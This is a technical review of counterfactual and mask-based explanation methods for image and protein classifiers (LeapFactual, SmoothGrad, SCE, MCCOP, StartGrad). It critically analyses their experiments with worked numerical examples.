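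Now suppose that the true boundary is at 0 but the classifier's is at −1. (For simplicity, this example ignores the effect of the misclassified faces on the flow.) Blending stops at −0.71, where the classifier outputs "smiling" for a face that isn't smiling. To go further, Cao and colleagues add "injection" leaps, in which the step size is larger for landing than for lifting. With their settings for handwritten digits, 0 for lifting and 0.1 for landing, each leap adds about 0.16. Five leaps take the code to 0.09, just past the true boundary. But the algorithm has no information about where that boundary is. Three leaps would have fallen short of it, and twenty would have reached 2.5, beyond the typical smiling face.

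The researchers state a theorem that lifting loses exactly the class information. Their proof assumes that, at the optimum, the lifted code depends only on the remaining features, such as handwriting style, which is most of what they set out to prove. Part of the theorem is easy to see directly, since nobody can tell which class a lifted code came from if the flow maps every class onto the same Gaussian noise. But a slanted 7 and a slanted 1 may still become different noise, so whether a leap preserves style has to be tested experimentally.

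### LeapFactual's experiments

The first test used Morpho-MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with tools for measuring stroke thickness, slant and other properties. The classifier had 96.6% accuracy. A gradient search through a VAE reached the target class for 83% of digits, a conditional VAE for 94%, LeapFactual for 98.7%, and LeapFactual with injection for 99.1%. LeapFactual also changed the digits' measured properties least. Area, for example, changed by 17% on average, compared with 25% for the gradient search and 26% for the conditional VAE.

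When Cao and colleagues added injection, all six measured properties moved further from the original, and the change in area rose to 23%. One would expect this of a method that deliberately moves the image further, but it contradicts their claim that injection did not compromise similarity.

The second test, which concerns learned and true boundaries, used Galaxy10 DECaLS, a dataset of about 18,000 galaxy images in ten classes. The researchers trained a weak classifier on 20% of the training data (81% accuracy) and a strong one on all of it (85%). They then made counterfactuals for the weak classifier and checked how often each classifier gave them the target label. Structural similarity to the original has a maximum of 1, which means the two images are identical.

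| Injection leaps | Weak classifier agrees | Strong classifier agrees | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 47.4% | 0.858 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 66.2% | 0.826 |
| 15 | 96.0% | 79.0% | 0.777 |
| 25 | 96.1% | 81.7% | 0.742 |
| 35 | 95.5% | 81.4% | 0.712 |

Without injection, more than half of the counterfactuals changed only the weaker model's predicted class. This suggests that the two classifiers' decision boundaries are much further apart than the 4-percentage-point difference in their accuracies implies.

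The researchers also added counterfactuals to the weak classifier's training data, labelled with the target class. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%. Counterfactuals with injection raised it to 82.4%, closing about 30% of the gap to the strong classifier's 85.3%. Mislabelled examples would explain the drop, because an image that only the weak classifier assigns to the target class often doesn't belong there.

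These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Cao and colleagues used the strong classifier's agreement to choose the injection settings. Someone who actually had only 20% of the labels would have no strong classifier to use. The strong classifier is also a rough substitute for the truth, since it misclassifies 15% of galaxies.

In the third test, the method turned neutral faces into smiling ones and vice versa, at a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, stood in for a human annotator, and the method used only its labels. Ten blending leaps reached the target label for 95.7% of faces, and twenty for 99.3%. This shows that LeapFactual works without gradients, but a human annotator would have to label 20,000 images to train the flow and then provide another label for each leap.

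Sevellec and colleagues tested LeapFactual on ordinary MNIST. Its images stayed closer to the source class than those from the two methods they compared it with, but were the least typical of the target class. They left LeapFactual out of their CIFAR-10 comparison because it needs a compact latent space, and a VAE that compresses the CIFAR-10 photographs enough to provide one leaves strong artefacts. Cao and colleagues also name large latent spaces as a limitation.

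### Better training data or a better explanation?

A counterfactual beyond the true boundary makes a better training example because its label is more likely to be right. But as an explanation, it can hide the mistake a user wants to find. Suppose the smile classifier switches to "smiling" as soon as the lips part. A search that stops at the learned boundary returns a face with slightly open lips and no smile, and anyone can see that the classifier is wrong. After injection, the same face has a broad smile. The viewer now agrees with the classifier and can't tell from the picture that parted lips alone would have changed the prediction.

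In the galaxy results, the 53% of ordinary counterfactuals that the strong classifier rejected were poor training data, but they also show where the weak classifier draws its boundary too early. Showing both the ordinary counterfactuals and those kept among realistic inputs would be more informative, since the difference between them indicates how far the learned boundary is from a more plausible one.

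A deeper problem is that the flow learns only what images of each predicted class look like, so the classifier contributes nothing except the labels. If every smiling face in the training set has a copyright tag and no other face does, a smile classifier that uses only the mouth and one that uses only the tag would assign the same labels to the training images and produce identical flows. Leaps would change the mouth and the tag together for both classifiers, and the only difference might be the leap at which the class flips. A filtered gradient would distinguish the two if the generator can draw the tag, because ∇m involves the mouth for one classifier and the tag for the other.

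CounterFlow (Sevellec et al., October 2026) pairs each training image with a similar image from the target class and learns to move pixels directly from one to the other, in a single pass with no latent space. It uses the classifier's gradient only during training, through a cross-entropy term with a weight of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, all of its counterfactuals reached the target class. In most of the paper's examples, the prediction flips early, and the rest of the path makes the image a more convincing example of the new class. A user who wants to locate the decision boundary would therefore learn more from the image at the flip than from the final one.

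*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a conditional normalising flow on the degree of agreement within an ensemble of models, and the user sets how much agreement a counterfactual should have. The method therefore relies on neither a single model's boundary nor knowledge of the true one. This protects a loan applicant whose bank may retrain its model before she applies again. However, the more agreement she asks for, the less the counterfactual depends on the particular model used to refuse her loan.

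## Smoothing the classifier's gradients

A generator can keep a search among realistic faces, but if the classifier's response to those faces has a ripple, the search still has to follow it. One way round this is to replace the gradient at each point with its average over a neighbourhood:

ḡ(x) = E[∇m(x + ε)]

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the width of the neighbourhood. Averaging the gradient gives the same result as averaging the margin and then differentiating. A search that follows ḡ therefore descends a different function from the classifier's own margin, and that function may cross zero somewhere else.

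### What averaging does to the ripple

In the earlier example of a small ripple on a straight margin, m(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x), a search that starts at x = 0.5 and follows the raw slope in small steps gets stuck almost at once. It moves by less than 0.001 before it reaches a local minimum, and every ripple between there and the boundary has another one. Averaging changes the slope to

1 + 5 exp(−(500s)²/2) cos(500x)

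The slope still ranges from −2.0 to 4.0 at s = 0.002, but at s = 0.004 it stays between 0.3 and 1.7, so the search keeps moving in the right direction. The slope becomes positive everywhere at about s = 0.0036, just over a quarter of a ripple's length.

Averaging also blurs narrow features that affect the classifier's decision. Suppose the margin is x² − 0.01, so the target class covers only the inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. Averaging adds s² to this margin. At s = 0.05 the target region shrinks to ±0.087, and at s = 0.1 it disappears. But the averaged slope is still 2x, so a search that follows it can still find the region if it checks the class on the original margin.

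### SmoothGrad and SmoothDiff

SmoothGrad estimates the average by adding random noise to N copies of the input:

ḡ(x) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i ∇m(x + ε_i)

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives the usual reason for smoothing gradients: the derivative can fluctuate so sharply at small scales that its value at one point is less informative than its average over nearby points.

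The estimate is noisy. In the ripple example with s = 0.005, the slopes at the individual copies have a standard deviation of about 3.5. Averaging 50 copies leaves an error of about 0.5, and reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 1,250. Each copy needs its own backward pass, and a counterfactual search needs a new average at every step.

Smoothing also requires choosing s. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that people often set it by hand or by a rule of thumb, and that the smoothing then adds noise of its own, which the paper links to samples outside the valid range of inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the width whose filter best matches the classifier's frequency spectrum, but they derive this from their formula for squared gradients, which the ripple example contradicts. In a photograph with 30,000 values, noise of 0.1 per value moves the image by about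 17 in Euclidean distance. Redrawing the mouth in the earlier example moved it by only 11.2, and the noisy copies are unlike anything in the training data.

*Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SmoothDiff, which avoids much of the sampling. SmoothDiff splits the expected gradient into parts that belong to separate layers and smooths only the nonlinear units that cause the shattering. A ReLU network's gradient is the product of the matrices given earlier, and noise changes only the diagonal ones, whose zeros and ones show which units are on. Averaging layer by layer replaces each zero or one with the probability that the unit is on. The product of these averages equals the average of the whole product only if units in different layers switch independently, so this faster method introduces some error.

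### Does smoothing make the gradient less faithful?

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) warns that a smoothed gradient is not guaranteed to represent the original one. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, go further and treat smoothness and faithfulness as a trade-off. They measure the loss of faithfulness by how much the explanation's frequency content changes when a smoother function replaces the network.

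Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their infidelity measure is the average squared error in using an explanation to predict how the output responds to a substantial change in the input. Their sensitivity measure is how much the explanation changes when the input moves slightly. On MNIST digits, SmoothGrad lowered the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, where they multiplied the gradient by the input, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 but sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

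They also prove that smoothing lowers infidelity if the explanation's errors at neighbouring points largely cancel and the function varies little compared with those errors. (The theorem as printed allows this second ratio to be as high as 1/√2. Above 1/4 its upper bound on infidelity is negative, which is impossible, so the condition needs to be stricter.)

The ripple example reconciles the two views by showing that the raw gradient is more faithful to what happens right next to the input, and the smoothed gradient to what happens further away. Where the raw slope is 6, a step of 0.001 changes the margin by 0.0058. The raw slope predicts a change of 0.006, and the smoothed slope only 0.001. A step of 0.1 changes the margin by between 0.08 and 0.12, which is close to the smoothed slope's prediction of 0.1 and far from the raw slope's 0.6. A counterfactual search that starts far from the boundary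 therefore needs the smoothed gradient.

Low sensitivity alone doesn't make an explanation useful. Yeh and his co-authors point out that an explanation that is the same for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity. They also asked 16 people to judge from heat maps whether a classifier relied on a picture or on the caption beside it. People were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing. With an explanation optimised for low infidelity on this task, they were right 88% of the time.

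### Softplus and smoothed surrogates

Another way to get smoother gradients is to use a smoother network. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a rounded version of ReLU. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, while Softplus's slope rises gradually, from 0.12 at z = −2 through 0.5 at z = 0 to 0.88 at z = 2.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues rounded the ReLU into a similar curve by averaging it over Gaussian noise. The slope of the rounded unit is the probability that a ReLU would be on if its input were noisy, which also appears in a layer-by-layer average. They trained networks that differed only in the amount of rounding on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, using ten random seeds for each dataset. On average, networks with more rounding had gradient maps with less fine detail.

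Softplus doesn't guarantee a smooth network, though. If a unit's input is 1,000 times a pixel value, the unit's slope still goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 when that pixel changes by less than 0.01. The weights also have to be moderate, which depends on training.

For a classifier that already exists, one can train a smoothed surrogate. This is a second network that learns to reproduce the first one's outputs, a process called distillation, under conditions that favour gradual gradients. Bender and colleagues use one in their Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). They give the surrogate units that combine Softplus with the leaky ReLU, and train it adversarially. They also add two other techniques to its training:

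- MixUp blends two training images and asks for the same blend of their labels. An image that is 70% one face and 30% another should get 70% of the first label and 30% of the second, which encourages the output to change evenly between them.
- Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% with something less certain.

Zeid and Bender (2026) describe the same recipe in more detail in *SCE-LITE-HQ*. They claim that replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU and Softplus makes the gradient continuous everywhere. That is true of Softplus, but the slope of leaky ReLU still jumps at zero, though by slightly less than ReLU's. As they write the training objective, only one of its four terms involves the classifier they want to explain. The other three use the training labels, so the surrogate may be pushed towards the correct label on images that the original classifier gets wrong.

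Label smoothing also reduces softmax saturation in the surrogate. With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the surrogate's target probability is 95%, which corresponds to a margin of about 2.9. The softmax multiplier p (1 − p) is then 0.048, about a thousand times larger than at a margin of 10. A surrogate can therefore prevent saturation from stalling a search, even if the original margin has no ripple.

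### How the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer works

After training the surrogate, SCE starts from the original photograph and repeats these steps:

1. Add noise to the current image, remove it with a diffusion model, and compute the gradient of the surrogate's output back through the denoising.
2. Take a step down this gradient.
3. Cancel any part of the change that repeats an earlier counterfactual for the same photograph.
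4. Restore the original pixels outside the regions that are changing most.
5. Stop if the original classifier's output has fallen below a threshold.

The search takes its direction from the surrogate and stops when the original classifier's margin reaches a set threshold. On the ripple margin, this gets the search past the local minima, but with a threshold of zero it would still stop at the first flip, which soon reverses. A threshold of −0.02 would take it past the whole rippled strip.

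Bender and colleagues report the flip rate, the share of attempts that change the original classifier's prediction. To detect adversarial results, they distil another model from the original, starting from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also change the new model's prediction. The idea is that a flip that depends on an accident of the original's weights probably won't carry over to a network with different weights.

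They also measure sparsity, which is high when a counterfactual changes one meaningful attribute much more than the rest, and diversity, which is high when two counterfactuals for the same photograph change different attributes. For images with a large and a small competing feature, the dominant rate compares how often the counterfactual changes the large one with how often it really dominates. (This can exceed 100%.)

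### Removing one part at a time

The ablation used a synthetic dataset called Square. Each image is a small square on a plain background, and the label depends on whether the square is bright. In the training data, the background's brightness correlates with the square's, and because the background covers many more pixels, the network learns to use that instead. Bender and colleagues then removed one part of SCE at a time (all figures are percentages):

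| Removed | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 |
| Generative constraint | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 74.8 |
| Sparsity | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 6.5 |
| Diversity | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 7.4 |

Without smoothing, the search rarely reaches the other class. Bender et al. say that raw gradients leave searches stuck on plateaus or in local minima. The experiment can't separate these two problems because it removes the whole surrogate at once, including label smoothing. Step 4 may make matters worse by erasing small changes before they build up.

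The drop to 2% probably reflects SCE's particular combination of parts more than a general problem with raw gradients. DiME and FastDiME, which also use the original classifier's gradients, flipped 31.9% and 24.0% of the same images, though ACE flipped only 3.4%.

On Square, removing the generative constraint but keeping the surrogate lowered the non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%, so smoothing did not remove the need to keep the images realistic.

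### Comparison with ACE, DiME and FastDiME

Bender and colleagues compared the four methods on six tasks. One of these, Camelyon17, consists of microscope images of tissue that is either benign or malignant. They chose a subset in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so the network could learn to recognise the hospital. Two other tasks use smiling faces with the copyright tag described earlier. Each cell gives the flip rate and then the non-adversarial rate, in percent:

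| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 99.0 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 91.0 | 100.0 / 78.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
| CelebA, blond | 51.0 / 80.4 | 92.0 / 64.1 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smiling with tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Smiling with tag, vision transformer | 59.0 / 54.6 | 90.0 / 15.6 | 75.0 / 10.7 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
| Square | 3.4 / 100.0 | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 100.0 / 96.1 |
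| Camelyon17 | 56.5 / 29.2 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

They write that SCE has the best non-adversarial rate on five of the six tasks, but in the table it leads on only four, with ACE ahead on the plain smiling task and Square. They presumably discounted ACE's 100% on Square because it comes from only 3.4% of the attempts. That would be sensible, but the same objection applies to any non-adversarial rate paired with a low flip rate.

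Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that flipped both models. On the smiling task, SCE has the lowest share at 75%, compared with 78% for FastDiME, 91% for DiME and 97% for ACE. On Camelyon17, SCE has a perfect non-adversarial rate, but its share of all attempts is 53%, only moderately ahead of FastDiME's 46.5%. SCE keeps much more of its lead on blond hair, with 89% against 59% for DiME.

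SCE produced the most diverse counterfactuals on every task, though only modestly so on Camelyon17 (33.6%, against 18.6% for ACE). For smiling faces, it flipped the prediction either by covering the smile with heavy makeup or by outlining the face in black without changing the smile. For blond hair, it changed either the hair colour or the features that make a face look male or female.

A counterfactual with a black outline and an unchanged smile can still count as non-adversarial if the judging model makes the same mistake as the original classifier. This seems right for an explanation, because users would want to know about a flaw that survives distillation. But the non-adversarial rate doesn't measure whether the new label is correct, so it doesn't correspond to Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example.

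### Changing only the gradient

SCE requires a diffusion model trained on the dataset in question. Zeid and Bender's SCE-LITE-HQ replaces that model with large pretrained generators, Stable Diffusion 3 for faces and PathLDM for tissue. It searches in the generator's latent space and uses FastDiME's one-step estimate of the denoised image. It took 0.66 seconds per image, compared with 32.4 for SCE. It also works at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and at that resolution it found a link between blond hair and blue eyes that FastDiME did not find at a lower resolution.

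Their most useful experiment for this question changed only the source of the gradient, with blond hair in CelebA as the task. One alternative source was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the input.

| Gradient | Non-adversarial rate (%) | Share of attempts flipping the judging model (%) | Sparsity (%) | Diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 44.4 | 28.0 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
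| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 56.0 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| SmoothDiff | 52.2 | 35.0 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 55.4 | 36.0 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| SmoothGrad × integrated gradients | 29.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 | 67.3 |
| SmoothDiff × integrated gradients | 34.3 | 23.0 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| Smoothed surrogate | 86.7 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 |

All seven rows are consistent with a test of 100 photographs in which raw gradients flipped the original classifier 63 times, SmoothGrad 70 times and the surrogate 83 times. If those counts are right, the surrogate's 6.7-point lead over SmoothGrad in the non-adversarial rate is about as large as the standard error of that difference. The surrogate's lead in the share of attempts that flip the judging model, 72% against 56%, is more convincing.

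Smoothing also reduced diversity, from 75.5% to 62.4% with the surrogate. Zeid and Bender call the result "competitive", but the drop is noticeable. It isn't necessarily bad, because two runs can end in different places just because the gradient is irregular, and more than half of the raw-gradient flips were adversarial by this measure. Still, a user who wants to see every feature that can change the prediction may see fewer of them.

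SmoothDiff did much worse than SmoothGrad, which is odd because both are meant to estimate the same average. Zeid and Bender don't explain the difference. SmoothGrad's random errors may help the search escape local minima, or averaging the layers separately may lose something that matters for a search but not for a heat map.

### A judge trained like the guide

The judging model in SCE-LITE-HQ is a smoothed classifier that Zeid and Bender trained in much the same way as the surrogate that guides the search. If one of these networks classifies an image as blond, the other probably will too, whether or not the original classifier uses the same features. This favours the surrogate over every other row of the table. Bender and colleagues' judging model is also a distilled copy, so SCE may have a similar advantage over ACE, DiME and FastDiME.

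The SmoothGrad row is fairly good evidence against this objection. SmoothGrad takes its gradients from the original classifier and shares no training with the judge, yet it doubled the share of attempts that flipped the judge, from 28% to 56%. So smoothing seems to help a great deal by itself, and shared training could account for at most the remaining rise to 72%. A judge with a different architecture and ordinary training would test that remaining rise more fairly.

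The surrogate may also leave out fine structure that the original classifier relies on. SCE checks whether each counterfactual also flips the original's prediction. This rules out counterfactuals that work only on the surrogate, but it doesn't show that the original responded to the features a viewer notices. If a counterfactual changes both the hair and the eyebrows, and the original uses only the eyebrows, the check succeeds but a viewer may still think that hair matters.

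The search may also fail to flip the prediction when the original classifier depends on something the surrogate can't represent. This may be part of the reason SCE flipped only 81% of predictions on the smiling task, while the other methods flipped nearly all of them. A user should probably treat such failures as information about the classifier and try the raw gradient on those images.

### Smoothing a protein predictor

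In *Protein Counterfactuals via Diffusion-Guided Latent Optimization* (2026), Kłos, Bender and Kades look for the smallest set of mutations that would change a predicted property of a protein, such as whether it is stable. Their method, MCCOP, represents the protein as a list of continuous numbers, follows the predictor's gradient at the five most sensitive positions, and uses a diffusion model to keep the result plausible.

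They smooth the predictor itself instead of training a surrogate. Besides Softplus and adversarial examples, they limit the size of each layer's weights and penalise large gradients. The table shows the average gradient length before and after, along with AUROC, the chance that the predictor scores a random protein with the property above a random one without it:

| Property | Gradient length before | After | AUROC before | After |
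|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 1.38 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Fluorescence | 2.21 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Enzyme activity | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The reduction is nearly fourfold for stability but only about 8% for activity. Kłos and colleagues take shorter gradients as a sign of a smoother decision boundary, but this doesn't follow. Dividing a predictor's output by four makes its gradient a quarter as long but doesn't change the boundary or the gradient's direction at any point.

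Proteins offer a clearer test for adversarial results than images do, because no judging model is needed. If the changed numbers still decode to the original amino acid sequence, the protein has not changed. Plain gradient descent on the unsmoothed predictor flipped every prediction without producing a single mutation. With MCCOP, only 1% to 3% of successful results were adversarial. MCCOP succeeded for all proteins on stability and activity, with about 2.3 and 2.5 mutations on average, but for 19% on fluorescence, where a genetic algorithm succeeded for 36%.

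The low adversarial rate is partly due to the stopping rule. MCCOP stops early only once the decoded sequence differs from the original, a condition the plain search didn't have. Kłos and her co-authors do say that adversarial rates rose significantly without the smoothing, but they give no figures.

A few results have better support because their labels come from laboratory measurements rather than another neural network. For 38 of the nearly 7,000 proteins across the three datasets, MCCOP produced a sequence identical to one already in the data with the opposite label. Several of these matches were in the held-out test set.

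They also question whether smoothing suits proteins. A single mutation can abruptly destroy a protein's function, so an accurate predictor may need sharp transitions. They suggest filtering out only a chosen range of frequencies instead of smoothing everything. Since they smooth the predictor before explaining it, their counterfactuals explain the smoothed version. This matters less if people then use that version, which they might because its AUROC is higher.

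### Repairing the classifier

The non-adversarial rate always depends on a second model. Bender and colleagues' other test is to see whether the counterfactuals help to fix the classifier. They use a procedure that Bender had developed earlier with other researchers, in which a simulated user with perfect knowledge inspects the counterfactuals and proposes corrections to the training data. The classifier then trains again. The gain is the share of its errors that this removes, measured on images without the spurious correlation:

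gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before

If accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, for example, the gain is 12/40, or 30%. Zeid and Bender ran the same test on Camelyon17 and on a version of the blond-hair task in which most blond people were women and most dark-haired people were men.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE | SCE-LITE-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling with tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8 | 3.0 | 8.25 | 69.6 | – |
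| Smiling with tag, vision transformer | 16.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 30.9 | – |
| Square | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 | – |
| Camelyon17 | 7.0 | −3.8 | 16.3 | 22.0 | 47.9 |
| Blond, correlated with gender | 13.4 | 21.7 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 21.6 |

The first four rows are the best evidence that SCE's counterfactuals reveal what the classifier uses, since a method can't score well here just by agreeing with a distilled copy. But they don't isolate the effect of smoothing. On Square, removing the surrogate cut SCE's gain from 93.4% to zero, but removing the generative constraint also cut it to 32.8%, and removing the sparsity step cut it to 68.7%. On Camelyon17, SCE-LITE-HQ more than doubled SCE's gain with the same kind of surrogate, so something else must explain the improvement. Zeid and Bender credit the pretrained generator, which was trained on more varied data.

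The last row is harder to reconcile with the case for smoothing. DiME's non-adversarial rate on that task was only 19.5%, compared with 98.9% for SCE, yet retraining on DiME's counterfactuals removed more of the classifier's errors. One possible reason is that retraining on adversarial images with corrected labels is a form of adversarial training, which could improve the classifier without anyone learning why it was wrong.

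## Mask-based explanations and the sudden drop in class probability

A mask explains a prediction by removing parts of the input rather than redrawing them. The search for a mask, like the search for a counterfactual, is difficult because the class probability hardly changes until the masked image is near the decision boundary, and because the gradient has many irregularities that a flexible mask can exploit.

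### The mask objective and the filler

With mask r and filler b, the masked image is again x_r = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ b. To find a deletion mask, Fong and Vedaldi minimise

p_s(x_r) + λ₁ ‖1 − r‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇r(u)‖^β

The first term is the probability of the source class, and the second charges for the deleted area. The third, the total variation, charges for differences between neighbouring mask values. With β = 3, which they use, one full jump from 0 to 1 costs four times as much as two half jumps, so masks tend to get soft edges. A preservation mask maximises the probability and pays for the retained area instead:

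−p_s(x_r) + λ₁ ‖r‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇r(u)‖^β

The result depends partly on the filler, the content that replaces the masked region. An average colour or random noise hides the region completely but can leave sharp edges that no photograph would contain. Blurring removes detail but keeps the rough colours. In ExtremalMask, a method for time series, a small network learns the filler together with the mask. Its objective, given in *Start Smart* (Uendes, Yu and Hoogendoorn, 2025), penalises large filler values, presumably because the network could otherwise add evidence of its own. A generative model can also fill the region with realistic content, which turns the masked image into a counterfactual limited to that region.

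Some predictions can't be changed by any deletion mask. If the smile classifier labels a face "not smiling", it will probably give a completely blurred face the same label, because that class is mostly an absence of evidence for a smile. Changing the prediction requires adding a smile.

### Half the evidence gone, 95% confidence left

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "smiling", now the source class, with a margin of 8. An image made only of filler has a margin of −2, and the margin falls linearly as the mask removes evidence.

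| Evidence removed | Margin | Probability of "smiling" | Fall in probability per further 1% removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.003 |
| 30% | 5 | 0.993 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.953 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.500 | 2.5 |
| 90% | −1 | 0.269 | 2.0 |
| 100% | −2 | 0.119 | 1.0 |

Removing the first half of the evidence lowers the probability by less than 5 percentage points, and removing the next 40% lowers it by 68 points. The network responds equally strongly to both removals, and the difference between the two drops comes entirely from the saturated softmax.

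To see how this affects the optimiser, suppose the evidence is spread evenly over the photograph, and let c be the penalty for deleting the whole photograph. A deletion search minimises p + c·a, where p is the probability of "smiling" and a is the share deleted. Starting from the full photograph, it deletes nothing unless c is below 0.0034. At c = 0.5, a search that starts with less than 51% deleted returns to the full photograph, while one that starts with more deletes everything. At c = 2, a search that starts with 99% deleted restores the photograph until 90% is left deleted, where p is 28%. From the same starting point, the search stops at 84% deleted when c = 2.4 and restores the whole photograph when c = 2.6.

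The result can depend on the starting mask and on a small change in the penalty. This is presumably why Fong and Vedaldi start from a centred circle rather than the full image. They choose the smallest circle whose blurring lowers the class probability by 99% as much as blurring the whole image would, which puts the search beyond the steep part of the curve.

A preservation search has less trouble starting from the full photograph, because deleting a little barely lowers the class probability. For the same reason, its first steps provide little information about what to keep. Every pixel carries the same penalty, so the search deletes the mouth and the background together until the probability begins to fall. In the example, the search stops with 51% deleted at c = 0.5 and 70% deleted at c = 2, and above c = 2.5 it deletes everything.

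A hinge loss on the margin would work better here. A deletion search that minimises max(0, m) + c·a stops on the boundary, with 80% deleted, from any starting point and for any weight c below 10.

### How a free mask exploits the gradient

The example assumes that the mask removes evidence a person would recognise. But a mask with a separate value for every pixel can lower the class probability with smaller changes that don't remove that evidence.

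Take a black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels with a margin of 3. Every pixel differs from the filler by 0.5, and the derivative of the margin has a size of 0.01 at every pixel but a random sign. Moving a pixel towards the filler then lowers the margin at about half the pixels. If the mask is 0.88 at those pixels and 1 everywhere else, and the gradient stays roughly constant, the margin falls by

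5,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 3

The photograph is now on the decision boundary, with the mouth still clearly visible under a faint speckle. The area penalty is the sum of 1 − r over all pixels, so this mask gets the same penalty as deleting 6% of the photograph. If the mouth covers 8%, the speckle gets a smaller penalty than deleting the mouth would.

Fong and Vedaldi found that optimising their objective strongly favoured masks of this kind. Besides the swirls on the cup described earlier, one mask added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the classifier was supposed to recognise. Noise and constant colours produced such artefacts more easily than blurring did because they allow sharper contrasts.

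### Earlier remedies

Fong and Vedaldi's main remedy was a coarse mask with cells of 8 by 8 pixels, which they enlarge and smooth before applying. In the speckle example, the 64 derivatives in a cell have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about a tenth of their combined size. Deleting every cell whose removal lowers the margin, which is half the photograph, would then lower it by only 2.5. Deleting the mouth now reaches the boundary while removing less of the photograph. However, a coarse mask can't trace a thin object, and irregularities wider than a cell remain.

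They also randomly shifted the mask by up to three pixels relative to the image during the search. A speckle that depends on exact alignment fails after such a shift, while a mask over the whole mouth still works.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fixed the mask's area in advance and looked for the best mask of that size. This removes the penalty c, and therefore the sudden jumps between deleting most of the image and deleting nothing. The probability can still be saturated at the chosen area.

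I-GOS, from the same year, addresses the very small gradient at the start of the search by replacing the gradient at the current masked image with an average of the gradients along the path to the fully deleted image. In the example above, the average slope between the full photograph and the filler is 0.88, about 260 times the slope at the start. A deletion search could therefore start with any penalty on deletion below 0.88, instead of below 0.0034.

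Two later methods, CartoonX (2022) and ShearletX (2023), first rewrite the image as a sum of patterns, then use the mask to keep or delete whole patterns. The patterns are either wavelets, which each have a position and scale, or shearlets, which also have a direction. For ShearletX and its wavelet counterpart WaveletX, the objective also penalises the brightness of the remaining image, because a few broad patterns can fill a large area. The ShearletX paper measured artefacts directly by counting edges that appear in the explanation but not in the original image.

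### StartGrad

Uendes and his co-authors leave the objective alone and change only the starting mask. Vision methods usually start with every mask value at 1, and time-series methods with every value at 0.5. Their method, StartGrad, starts from the classifier's gradient:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each pixel, or to each wavelet or shearlet coefficient.
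2. Take absolute values, and for a colour image keep the largest of the three channels.
3. Replace each value with its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pixel whose gradient is larger than 90% of the others starts at 0.9.

Most gradient values are tiny and a few are very large, so dividing by the largest would leave nearly the whole mask close to zero. Ranking the values avoids this. With two classes, softmax saturation also doesn't affect the ranks, because it changes only the gradient's length.

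Starting the mask at all ones is especially uninformative for the pixel masks in these tests, which are optimised to preserve the prediction by minimising the squared difference between the classifier's outputs for the masked and original images. The two images are identical at first, so this difference and its gradient are exactly zero. The first step therefore depends only on the area penalty, which penalises every pixel equally.

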